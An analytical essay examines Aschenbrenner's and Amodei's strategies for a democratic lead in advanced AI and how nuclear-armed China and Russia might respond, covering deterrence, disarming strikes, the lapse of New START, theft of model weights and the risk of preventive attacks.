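# Democratic strategies for AI superiority and the reaction of nuclear-armed rivals

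## What would decisive AI superiority mean against a nuclear power?

Some influential policy proposals call for the United States and its allies to win a decisive lead in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and then offer their rivals a deal from a position of strength. The main rivals, China and Russia, both have nuclear weapons, which for eighty years have allowed states to live safely beside much stronger enemies. This strategy therefore depends on how a nuclear-armed state reacts when it sees itself falling behind.

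Two texts from 2024 set out the strategy most fully. In June Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He wrote for Washington as much as for San Francisco, and he complains that people in San Francisco who herald the technology forget that it is a matter of national security. In October Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay, written for general readers, is mostly about what AI could do for health and prosperity, but it also proposes an "entente" of democracies. The two plans differ in tone and in what they would offer, but both call for gaining the lead first and then bargaining. Aschenbrenner would have the United States use its lead to enforce safety norms on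 everyone else, while Amodei would trade a share of AI's benefits for the rivals' agreement to stop competing.

### How a weak state can be safe

Nuclear deterrence rests on *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Suppose a strong state is thinking of conquering a weak one that has this capability. The strong state's army would win every battle, but if the weak state could still fire even a handful of warheads after the worst its enemy could do, the victor would lose several of its own cities. Hardly any conquest is worth that. Both governments can work this out beforehand, so the strong state does not attack. Deterrence therefore depends on the stronger government believing that some weapons would survive and that somebody would still be willing and able to fire them. It does not depend on the weak state's tanks or aircraft, or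 on whether it has as many warheads as its enemy.

North Korea is the extreme case. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), put its arsenal at about 60 warheads against an American stockpile of 3,700. Its conventional forces are also much weaker than America's, yet an American president who ordered an invasion would risk nuclear strikes on Seoul, Tokyo and possibly Los Angeles. The strategist Bernard Brodie described this change in 1946, writing that armed forces had existed mainly to win wars and from then on would exist mainly to avert them. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute repeats the line in discussing whether superintelligence could bring a comparable break.

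The hard part of nuclear deterrence is making sure the weapons survive a surprise attack. The United States, Russia, Britain and France put nuclear missiles on submarines early because, as Kristensen and Korda explain, such an attack has relatively little chance of catching them. Launchers that move by road serve a similar purpose on land. A state can also plan to fire before the incoming warheads arrive, a posture called launch on warning, but then its leaders must trust their satellites and radars and decide within minutes.

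Nuclear weapons protect a state's survival, but they do not prevent every lesser attack. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, damaged several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers with drones in 2025, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. In May of that year, India hit Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), and both sides then took steps to avoid escalation. An AI lead might also hurt a rival in many ways that no government would answer with nuclear weapons. The difficult cases are those in which the lead threatens the rival's nuclear weapons or its regime's hold on power.

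### Superiority, first strikes and the security dilemma

A technological lead can settle a war on its own against a state without nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner's example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 292 dead and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. The lead must be larger to be decisive against a nuclear power. A *decisive advantage* is a lead large enough to defeat a rival's military, including its nuclear forces, without unacceptable losses. If the United States could beat China in every conventional battle but would lose Los Angeles in the process, it would have superiority without a decisive advantage.

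The most direct way to turn AI superiority into a decisive advantage over a nuclear power is a *disarming strike*, an attack that aims to destroy or disable a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. An example would be attacking all of China's silos, mobile launchers and missile submarines and cutting its command links within the same few minutes. Aschenbrenner thinks it likely that superintelligence would be "decisive enough even to preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent".

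"Preemptively" is imprecise there. Strategists usually reserve *pre-emptive attack* for a strike on an enemy that the attacker believes is about to attack. The standard example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967, though historians still argue about how imminent the danger was. A *preventive attack* comes earlier, because the attacker expects the balance of power to be worse later. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, for example, to stop Iraq from building a nuclear weapon. A state that is falling behind in AI would mostly have the preventive motive. It would be acting on a forecast that it can defend itself this year but perhaps not in three years, rather than on signs of an imminent attack.

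Such forecasts draw on the *security dilemma*, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. A current example is Golden Dome, President Trump's plan for a missile shield on the ground and in space. Washington presents it as a defence, but in May 2026 China and Russia jointly called it a threat to global strategic stability, GDN Online reported. The worry is presumably that a shield too thin to stop a full Russian salvo might still stop the few missiles left after a disarming strike. A defensive system therefore becomes more threatening as a first strike looks more plausible, whatever its builders intend.

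### Arsenals and arms control at the end of 2026

Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026 give a sense of how unequal the three largest nuclear forces are.

| | Deployed | In storage | Usable stockpile | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | none | 620 |

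Deployed warheads sit on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Stored warheads need some preparation before they can be used. Retired warheads are waiting to be dismantled and play no part in deterrence.

A little arithmetic shows what these numbers ask of an attacker. Let *N* be the number of warheads a state could use, *k* the fraction that a first strike disables, and *d* the fraction of the remainder that missile defences stop. The average number that arrive is then

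*N* × (1 − *k*) × (1 − *d*).

If a strike disabled 95 per cent of a country's warheads and missile defences stopped half of the rest, 15 or 16 of China's 620 warheads would get through, as would about 110 of Russia's 4,400. If the strike disabled 99 per cent and the defences stopped 90 per cent of the rest, an average of less than one Chinese warhead and about four Russian warheads would get through.

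The figures are only illustrations, and they overstate what China could fire at short notice. Kristensen and Korda think China normally keeps the vast majority of its warheads in storage. In an attack without warning, the relevant number might be closer to the 34 on deployment, though that estimate is very uncertain. Even the weaker of the two strikes would then leave an average of less than one warhead. The result would be completely different if a crisis gave Beijing time to move its warheads to the missiles. Specialists disagree about whether AI could push either fraction that high.

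No treaty now limits any of these forces. The last one, New START, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). (The deployed totals in the table are higher partly because they include weapons at bomber bases, which the treaty counted differently, and American tactical bombs in Europe, which it did not count.) The caps reflected second-strike reasoning. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, each country already had enough weapons to hold the other at risk and so could meet its security needs within the caps.

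New START expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing binding has replaced it. According to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, offered in September 2025 to keep to the central limits informally for a year. Trump called this a good idea, but Washington never formally answered. Only a conditional promise remains from Russia, whose foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that it would respect the limits only as long as the United States did. American officials want a wider agreement that covers Russia's tactical weapons and China's growing force. China says it will not join disarmament talks "at this stage" and that the two larger powers must cut first.

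Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no time frame and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, points out in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results, and that no negotiations are under way in any format.

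The security dilemma applies here too. Kimball told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that if Washington deploys more warheads, Russia will follow, and China will speed up its build-up to keep a force that can retaliate. SIPRI notes that American advocates of a larger arsenal justify it by pointing to China's new deployments. Advanced AI would enter a competition that already has no agreed ceiling and, because the treaty's data exchanges have stopped, less public information about what each side has.

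### Why China and Russia are different cases

China competes in AI itself and has laboratories at or near the frontier. One of them, DeepSeek, startled American observers with models that were capable and cheap to build. In 2024 Aschenbrenner ranked Chinese models no higher than those of second-tier American laboratories, but warned that China could catch up if it built more power plants and data centres than the United States and stole the key algorithms.

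China's nuclear force is much smaller than Russia's and is changing quickly. The government has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and repeated the promise in November 2025. For decades it also kept warheads apart from missiles in peacetime, which suits a state confident that enough would survive an attack to retaliate. Its recent conduct suggests less confidence. Kristensen and Korda report US Defense Department assessments that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos and sends missile submarines on near-continuous patrols. Its satellites can reportedly detect a missile launch within 90 seconds and get a warning to a command centre in three to four minutes. Kristensen and Korda write that these changes are apparently meant to strengthen China's second strike. The stockpile grew from about 600 warheads to 620 during 2025, but SIPRI considers 1,000 by 2030 possible,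 which would still be about a quarter of the present American or Russian stockpile.

Russia has the world's largest usable nuclear stockpile but no AI industry comparable with China's or America's. Its economy is barely a tenth the size of China's, according to The Korea Times, and sanctions bar most of its businesses from trading with the West. It has little prospect of winning a race to superintelligence, or of coming a close second. Kristensen and Korda think the mixed performance of its conventional weapons in Ukraine could make it rely more on its nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Moscow revised its nuclear doctrine, apparently widening the circumstances in which it might use them.

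Russian leaders already seem to worry about losing their ability to retaliate. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed, nuclear-powered torpedo that could operate autonomously, and the Modern War Institute article treats it partly as a sign that Moscow doubts the credibility of its deterrent. Russia also reportedly maintains Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system that passes launch authority down the chain of command if a strike cuts off the leadership, so killing Russia's leaders might not prevent retaliation. But some of the modernisation is going badly, and Sarmat, the new heavy intercontinental missile, is more than eight years late.

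A widening American lead would therefore affect China and Russia differently. China could respond by racing harder or by offering to slow its AI programme as part of a deal. Russia has no comparable programme to trade, so it could mainly offer nuclear restraint. Its stockpile is about seven times the size of China's and, other things being equal, would take longer to neutralise, but if Russia lost its deterrent it would have little else to fall back on. Terms that satisfied China might offer Russia nothing it wanted.

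### A reason to bargain and a reason to act first

The proposed deal is hard to time. While the lead is modest, a nuclear-armed rival is safe and has little need to accept a deal. Once the lead is decisive in the full sense, the rival can neither resist nor make the leader keep a promise. The bargain that Aschenbrenner and Amodei hope for seems to belong in between, when the rival believes its position is getting worse but still has something to trade. During that period, the rival also still has its nuclear weapons and can foresee a time when they may no longer protect it.

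Aschenbrenner thinks that an early treaty on AI safety would not hold and both sides would keep racing, because both governments would realise that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at the human level across the board). But officials in Beijing who accepted this reasoning and expected to lose the race would also have to consider what they could do before they lost.

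A rival would not know how many months it had before its opponent reached superintelligence. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, and even then some senior people in Washington did not want to believe that their monopoly was over. The Modern War Institute article predicts no comparable way to detect superintelligence, and says that neither side would probably have the intelligence to tell when the threshold had been crossed. A rival would therefore have to guess what was happening in its opponent's laboratories, and might wait until it was too late to act or move against a danger that was still years away.

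The proposals count on an American lead in AI large enough to make a nuclear-armed rival willing to bargain. The same lead may also give that rival a reason to act first, if it still has time to act and believes it will soon lose its ability to deter or resist.

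## How does Situational Awareness expect China and Russia to react?

In "The Free World Must Prevail", the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on military competition, Aschenbrenner expects China to spy, steal and build as fast as it can until it sees that it cannot win, and then to accept terms. He also expects a powerful temptation to strike first before then. He pays far less attention to Russia, though it has a larger nuclear arsenal than China.

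### From the Gulf War to a two-year lead

Situational Awareness begins with the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead can matter. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, had dug in, and roughly matched the coalition in troops, tanks and artillery. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq more than 3,000, and the death tolls were about as lopsided. The paper attributes this outcome to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, mostly guided munitions, early stealth and better sensors, which was decisive without being godlike.

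Situational Awareness then estimates how large a lead in AI would give a comparable military advantage. It imagines superintelligence running as billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that rate, each calendar year is worth at least ten years of ordinary progress, so a country two or three years ahead would have roughly the advantage that the coalition had over Iraq. If AI sped up military research threefold instead, the same lead would be worth only six to nine years of ordinary progress.

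Aschenbrenner extends the argument from Iraq to a nuclear power by listing ways to neutralize its arsenal. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers. Millions of mouse-sized drones would cross the border undetected and sabotage the weapons. Robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, and superintelligence might also find something new, such as a way to switch off the warheads remotely. He doesn't try to settle the technical question of whether any of this would work, but Chinese officials who find it plausible have reason to worry now. He admitted to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people in China would read the essays, and said he had published them anyway because the West needed waking up more.

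In that conversation, Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, which came out in the same month as the essays, Aschenbrenner was more careful about timing than he was in the essays. He was "pretty confident" that a country would have a decisive advantage once it had had superintelligence for two years and had robots to build with. He thought an earlier advantage, through hacking, new bioweapons or tricking the enemy's generals, was only a possibility. On this account, the leader would for a time have superintelligence running in a data centre but not yet have built the drones and interceptors to protect it.

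Situational Awareness calls for a "healthy lead" of about two years. It argues that with a lead of only two months, neither side could pause to check that its systems were under control, and new weapons would keep upsetting deterrence, perhaps every few weeks. With two years, the United States could spend six months on safety and still be ahead. This argument is mainly about avoiding accidents, and it is a good one, but it is less useful for predicting what a rival would do during those two years. A government two years behind, unlike one only two months behind, probably can't hope to win by racing, so it has to choose between settling and using some kind of force.

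### The offer and the two coalitions

Aschenbrenner writes that the United States would offer the deal late, "if and when it becomes clear" that it will decisively win. He told Patel that this has to be clear to China as well as to Washington. China and other adversaries would get a guarantee of noninterference in their affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits. In *The Project*, a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he adds a promise not to use superintelligence offensively against countries that accept. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about the AI they deploy, and accept limits on applications with military uses.

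Aschenbrenner was less precise and more generous to China in an interview than in Situational Awareness. He said China could do what it wanted at home, would get its "slice of the galaxy", and would keep an agreed ratio of computing power, with AI systems on opposing sides helping to enforce the limit. He didn't specify the ratio. Earlier in the interview, he worried that if Gulf states seized a quarter of the relevant computing power, a three-to-one lead over them would be too small, because their share could still run tens of millions of brilliant AI scientists and perhaps design bioweapons. By that standard, China's share would have to be very small.

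Situational Awareness proposes two coalitions around the deal. The inner one would build superintelligence together, on the model of the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. It would include Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their part in the chip supply chain, and other NATO members for their industry. The outer coalition would offer many more countries, including dictatorships, benefits in exchange for restraint. Its models are the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme of civilian nuclear help.

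China would presumably belong to the outer group and live under rules the inner group had written. The consent clause might still be worth something to China, because an American president who wanted to attack would first need agreement from London or Tokyo. Aschenbrenner mentions the clause as a check on the coalition's members, not as an assurance to China.

### Why he thinks an earlier treaty would fail

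The danger of the race gives the United States and China a reason to agree beforehand not to run it, but Aschenbrenner argues that "breakout", secretly or suddenly abandoning such an agreement, would be too easy and too rewarding.

Aschenbrenner compares two kinds of arms control, one of which is much more vulnerable to cheating. In the 1980s Washington and Moscow began cutting from around 60,000 nuclear weapons towards 10,000 or so, in the round numbers he gave Patel. If one of them had then cheated and built up to 20,000, each could still have destroyed the other, so the cheat would have gained almost nothing. A rogue state that went from no bombs to one wouldn't have threatened the balance either. But if everyone had agreed to go down to zero, the first country to build a bomb could have dictated terms to the rest. His other example is Germany between the wars, which built the Luftwaffe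 in a crash programme while its neighbours had little modern air power.

Situational Awareness doesn't use this notation, but its argument can be stated in terms of two quantities. Let *G* be the lead a country can gain by cheating before the others notice and catch up, and let *D* be the lead that would be decisive. An agreement is stable as long as *G* is well below *D*. With thousands of nuclear warheads on each side, *D* was out of reach. Situational Awareness argues that with superintelligence, *D* could shrink to a few months, and a country could gain that much by starting an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) in data centres it already had. The agreement could fail even if neither government had bad intentions, since each would have to fear that the other was about to start. By the time governments were convinced enough to sign, they would also know how valuable winning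 would be.

Patel objected that data centres are easier to police than warheads. They are huge and fixed, satellites and power use can reveal them, and a cruise missile could destroy one whose owner cheated. Aschenbrenner replied that this vulnerability was what made the period so volatile, but he didn't address inspection. He could have given a better reply by repeating what he had said earlier in the interview, that computing used to train new models is hard to distinguish from computing used to run existing ones. An inspector might know exactly how much electricity a data centre consumed and still not know whether it was being used to serve customers or to develop a new model.

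Situational Awareness's argument that a treaty wouldn't hold now is strongest if a lead of two or three months is decisive, but this is the claim it is least certain about. If the decisive lead, *D*, is closer to the two years it is confident about, inspectors under a decent agreement would have some time to catch a cheat. The same logic explains why it expects a deal to hold later. Once the United States is two years ahead, a rival that cheats and gains three months is still well behind. However, the United States could abandon the deal and race ahead whenever it liked, which is a large part of why its rivals would find the offer hard to believe.

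### From espionage to a first strike

Aschenbrenner expects China to compete without fighting for most of his scenario. He thinks the signs that will alarm Washington, such as automated software engineers and companies worth $10 trillion, will alarm Beijing too, and that Americans should plan for a "full-throated" Chinese effort. In the decade before he wrote, China had built roughly as much new generating capacity as the entire American grid has, so it could power giant data centres more easily than America could. He thinks its chips would be worse but good enough. China might also take fewer precautions.

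Theft would be quicker. *Situational Awareness* describes, in its security chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, the scenario that most worries Aschenbrenner, in which China or another adversary steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of an AI that can do AI research, just before the intelligence explosion begins. Even a country far behind could then start its own explosion and erase the American lead. He expects Chinese intelligence eventually to spend billions of dollars and employ thousands of people on stealing AI secrets, and perhaps to send special forces. An expert he consulted thought that China would probably get the weights if it made them its top priority, even after a crash security programme by the companies.

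To prevent theft, Aschenbrenner proposes data centres cut off from outside networks, guards and fortifications, vetted staff and help from the intelligence services. These measures make sense as a way to protect the lead, but they also take away China's least violent way to catch up. A government that can no longer steal the model may consider more seriously destroying the machines it runs on. Aschenbrenner doesn't discuss this effect of good security.

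Situational Awareness discusses the possibility of an attack more openly than its critics sometimes acknowledge. The offer is partly meant to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western projects. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner writes that everyone will have a big incentive to disable enemy clusters before their owners can use superintelligence to build missile defences or drone swarms and leave the others permanently behind. He told Patel that if Chinese leaders knew that a decisive American lead was coming and that destroying one data centre could stop it, "they might get desperate". Such an attack would be preventive, in the terms used earlier.

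The footnote leaves open the possibility that the leading side has this incentive too. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to prepare its own sabotage, and told Patel that it needed to be working on "a Stuxnet for the Chinese project". (Stuxnet was the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.) Chinese planners would therefore have little reason to be patient with an opponent that was pulling ahead and also preparing to wreck their chances of catching up.

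Situational Awareness also considers the risk that China might invade Taiwan, on which the United States depends for advanced chips. Aschenbrenner notes an "eerie convergence" between his estimate of around 2027 for AGI and the date by which many analysts thought China wanted to be ready to invade. He compares the situation to one in which most of the world's uranium had lain under Berlin in 1960. He writes that "all bets are off" if the AI race ends in the middle of a world war, and he sees a real chance that it will.

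Patel asked why China wouldn't invade Taiwan or blow up the data centre in Arizona if its worst outcome is an American victory in superintelligence and America is on course for one. He was describing a *cornered rival*, a nuclear-armed state that believes it will soon lose its ability to deter or resist and still has time to act. Aschenbrenner said that the United States would probably have to threaten nuclear retaliation for an attack on the data centre. He agreed that invading Taiwan looked appealing and ended his answer with "God help us all," though he suggested that a remote switch to disable the chip-making machines might reduce what China would gain.

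### What he offers against an attack

Situational Awareness relies mainly on the lead and the security programme to protect against an attack. Neither removes the motive for one. It also proposes keeping the big data centres in the United States and defending them against sabotage and assault, but concedes that they would be hard to defend early on, before superintelligence had produced new defences.

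Situational Awareness therefore falls back on nuclear threats. Its precedent is Eisenhower and Kennedy's protection of West Berlin, an exposed outpost, by threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear war. It calls the same policy for data centres "a terrible option" but says there may be no other. It also acknowledges an obvious weakness in the policy, which is that China could attack without leaving proof of who did it. A president might persuade Beijing that a missile strike on Texas would mean war, but would find it much harder to make that threat over an unexplained fault in a cooling system.

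Situational Awareness also relies on the United States offering its rivals a deal. Aschenbrenner writes that rivals will know they can't win and that "their only option is to come to the table". The same sentence mentions the last-ditch military attempts that he would rather avoid, so they have at least one other option. He could reasonably reply that this is why the United States should make the offer. A government that expects to survive under a tolerable deal has less reason to risk a strike, and on his premises it would be reckless not to offer one.

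Aschenbrenner expects that some time before America has the drones and interceptors to make victory safe, it will be clear that America is going to win, and he places the strongest incentive for a first strike in that interval. The offer would therefore reach Beijing when an attack is most tempting and can still succeed. Chinese leaders would have to believe the offer and prefer it to whatever they thought force could achieve. Aschenbrenner doesn't explain how they would learn that they had lost, what the United States should refrain from doing while they decided, or what happens if they refuse. When Patel began to ask whether any promise of this kind could be credible, he replied that AI would help to enforce it.

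Aschenbrenner suggested a different policy in the interview when, listing the tasks of a government AI project, he said that it would somehow have to "maintain mutually assured destruction with North Korea, Russia, and China". If he meant it, the United States would choose not to undermine its rivals' second-strike capability, which would address their central fear. But this is hard to reconcile with the essay, where he says that superintelligence would make it "simply no contest" and lists ways to disarm a nuclear power. A leading country with those abilities would also have to convince its rivals that it wouldn't use them, and he doesn't say how.

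*Situational Awareness* recognizes that the United States would fear losing its nuclear deterrent. In the chapter *The Project*, one of the government project's first jobs is to defend against stealthy drone swarms that could carry out a pre-emptive strike on that deterrent. The paper assumes that Washington would treat such a threat as an emergency and remake its forces within a few years. China would have the same reason to treat a threat to its own deterrent as an emergency, but fewer ways to respond.

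Aschenbrenner bases his confidence that China would settle on what a losing state ought to do, and he admits he has little else to go on. He told Patel that he found China "impenetrable", with no real sense of how its elite thinks or argues, and that this worried him. This is a serious gap in a strategy that depends on one decision by a handful of people in Beijing.

### Russia as a thief

Aschenbrenner treats Russia mainly as a state that might steal superintelligence. "The Free World Must Prevail" mentions Putin once, citing his advance in Eastern Europe as a sign of bad times. The security chapter lists Russia with Iran and North Korea among the dangerous and unpredictable countries whose hackers could steal American models. "The Project" says the United States must stop Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups from using superintelligence to hold the world hostage. Aschenbrenner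 told Patel that laboratories needed "Russia-proof security" because Russia could make bioweapons and swarms of tiny drones even with smaller data centres.

This is a sensible view of Russia as an AI power, but it leaves out Russia's nuclear arsenal. Russia's real worry is that its deterrent will become useless, and Aschenbrenner doesn't ask in any of these chapters what Moscow would do if it expected that. He touches on the worry only in a passing remark about preserving mutually assured destruction. The deal is for "China and other adversaries", so Russia could presumably sign, though it would have no real superintelligence project to give up.

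### Predictions and revisions since 2024

Aschenbrenner now expects superintelligence sooner than he did in 2024, when he predicted it by 2030. In a November 2026 letter to his hedge fund's investors, he forecast it for 2028, as Dina reported in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (2026). The fund had just lost 65 per cent in a quarter. According to 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, written for Tencent Technology, he thinks 2027 could bring roughly three years' worth of progress because AI has begun to speed up its own development. A second stage, in which AI designs chips and robots build data centres, would start from 2028. In his 2024 argument, the dangerous period falls between the arrival of superintelligence in a data centre and the deployment of new weapons. Under the new forecast, that period would begin in about two years.

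AI progress has sped up, but much less than Aschenbrenner's strategic argument requires. In the letter, he estimates that AI is advancing 1.5 to 2 times as fast as before. Situational Awareness expected in 2024 that an intelligence explosion would bring a decade of AI research in a single year. At double speed, a two-month lead equals four months of progress at the old rate, while at ten times the speed it would equal 20. The letter also shows that he is now closely tied to the other main version of the strategy, Amodei's, because his fund's largest private holding is Amodei's company, Anthropic.

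Aschenbrenner's forecasts about government have done badly so far. *Situational Awareness* predicted that by 2027 or 2028 Washington would run some form of AGI project, with the leading laboratories merged more or less voluntarily, trillions of dollars from Congress and a coalition of democracies. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) found that none of these three things had happened by May 2026. The deadline hasn't passed, so he may yet be right, and there have been partial signs of such a project. In 2024 a congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025), and a presidential order in November 2025 invoked the Manhattan Project in directing the national laboratories to work on AI for science. But chip policy has been inconsistent with seeking a two-year lead. In December 2025 the Trump administration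 said Nvidia could sell advanced processors to China if the government took a 25 per cent cut.

The record on China is mixed. Chinese spies targeted AI companies, according to a New Yorker profile by Stephen Witt that Prajan quotes in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026). But Dubach argues that China kept up mostly by reading papers and reverse-engineering American systems. His main example is DeepSeek, whose R1 model, released in January 2025, matched the reasoning ability of OpenAI's o1 within months and on a fraction of the budget. Dubach counts the absence of stolen weights against Aschenbrenner. This seems unfair, because Aschenbrenner had said that the models of 2024 were hardly worth stealing and that the danger would come later. But R1 does weaken his claim that China would get stuck once American laboratories stopped publishing, unless it stole their secrets. If a rival can work out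 the method on its own in a few months, even perfect security may not produce a healthy lead.

It is harder to say whether the Chinese state has mobilised as Aschenbrenner predicted. DeepSeek's successes are weak evidence of a national crash programme, because they are those of one company. Thompson, in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), notes that several AI experts insisted for a long time that China wasn't "AGI-pilled", Silicon Valley's term for people convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. Aschenbrenner had allowed for this in 2024, when he guessed that Beijing hadn't yet grasped AGI's importance and that American security only had to stay ahead of Beijing's interest in it.

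Others still share Aschenbrenner's fear of theft. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, warned in November 2026 that China could steal superintelligence in the middle of the intelligence explosion, and that the American laboratories would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he proposes that the laboratories pause further work on algorithms until they can protect their weights and secrets, whereas Aschenbrenner proposed bringing in the government and continuing the work.

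## How does Amodei's entente strategy expect autocracies to react?

Dario Amodei expects autocracies to compete for as long as they can, then accept a deal once they are isolated and outmatched. Aschenbrenner expects much the same but also worries about what Beijing might do just before it loses. Amodei says very little about that moment, even though he has come to doubt that nuclear weapons would protect a country from an opponent with far better AI.

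### The bargain in Machines of Loving Grace

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei writes about *powerful AI* because he finds the term AGI imprecise. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do remotely with a computer, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and hopes it could defeat most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty over five to ten years. Any government would want a share of those benefits, so he thinks democracies could ask for a lot in return.

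Amodei is less hopeful about peace. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, since it can help both sides in a conflict and seems especially useful for propaganda and surveillance. He also recalls that American policymakers wrongly expected trade to liberalise China. He concludes that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives so that they can set the terms on which it is introduced.

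Amodei proposes the *entente strategy* as his "current guess". A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply chain, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use the resulting lead to gain "robust military superiority" (the stick) and offer a share of AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy (the carrot). As more countries joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they would be better off taking the same bargain, giving up the competition to receive the benefits and avoid having to "fight a superior foe".

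In effect, Amodei's entente strategy assumes that an adversary will join the coalition if it expects to do better by joining than by continuing to compete. The coalition makes joining more attractive by offering benefits, and makes competing less attractive by withholding chips and building up its forces.

A nuclear-armed state has at least one more option, which is to use or threaten force while it still can. Call the expected value of that option *F*. *F* is normally terrible, which is why nuclear powers so rarely attack each other. But suppose the adversary doesn't trust the offer, so *J* stays low. If the coalition then pushes *C* below *F*, pressure meant to make the adversary accept the offer instead makes force its best remaining choice. The strategy therefore needs *J* to rise above *F* before *C* falls below it. Amodei says that balancing the carrot and the stick would take "extraordinarily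 wise decisions", but he doesn't discuss this risk.

If all went well, the result would be what Amodei calls an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia, however, kept its nuclear arsenal after 1991. The only nuclear reference in Amodei's section on peace and governance is to Atoms for Peace, which he uses as a rough model for sharing AI's benefits. He doesn't say whether "robust military superiority" would include the ability to disarm a nuclear power. If it did, China and Russia could not safely refuse the bargain.

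### The word "entente" and the missing RAND paper

Amodei took the name "entente" from the title of a forthcoming paper by RAND, a research organisation that does a lot of work for the American government. He says in a footnote that the paper sets out roughly the same strategy. Tegmark (2024) also credits the word to Amodei and RAND in *The Hopium Wars*, a post attacking the strategy as a race that nobody can win. The name is slightly unlucky because it recalls the alignment of Britain, France and Russia before 1914, which many Germans saw as encirclement.

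RAND doesn't seem to have published a paper with that title in the two years since, but it has published related work. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) describes six archetypal strategies that Washington could draw on. Another RAND report from 2025 uses "entente" for nearly the opposite idea, an understanding with China for the sake of long-term human security.

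*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran six times. Participants advising an imaginary American president first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. An American company then announced that it had reached AGI and asked for government support. Some participants worried most about AI safety and were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an entente with Beijing. Others worried most about falling behind and recommended speeding up American AI or countering China's progress. Those who believed that reaching AGI first would give a country an advantage called for a more aggressive response. Participants' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

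The participants were Americans playing a game, so the exercise can't show what Beijing would do. But it suggests that people on the threatened side become more willing to take risks when they believe that being first matters enormously, a belief central to the entente strategy. Chinese officials who share this belief may well react the same way.

### Doubts about the nuclear deterrent

Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 with a much darker essay about AI's dangers. The essay goes well beyond what he wrote about nuclear weapons in 2024, although the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called it entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements.

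In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that if one country's military controlled powerful AI and other countries had nothing like it, the result would be like a war between humans and mice. He isn't sure that nuclear weapons would still protect the weaker side. Powerful AI might find ways to detect and strike missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that watch for launches. An AI-armed state might also take over another country through surveillance and propaganda, so gradually that there was never an obvious moment for a nuclear response. He allows that all of this may be infeasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to count on that.

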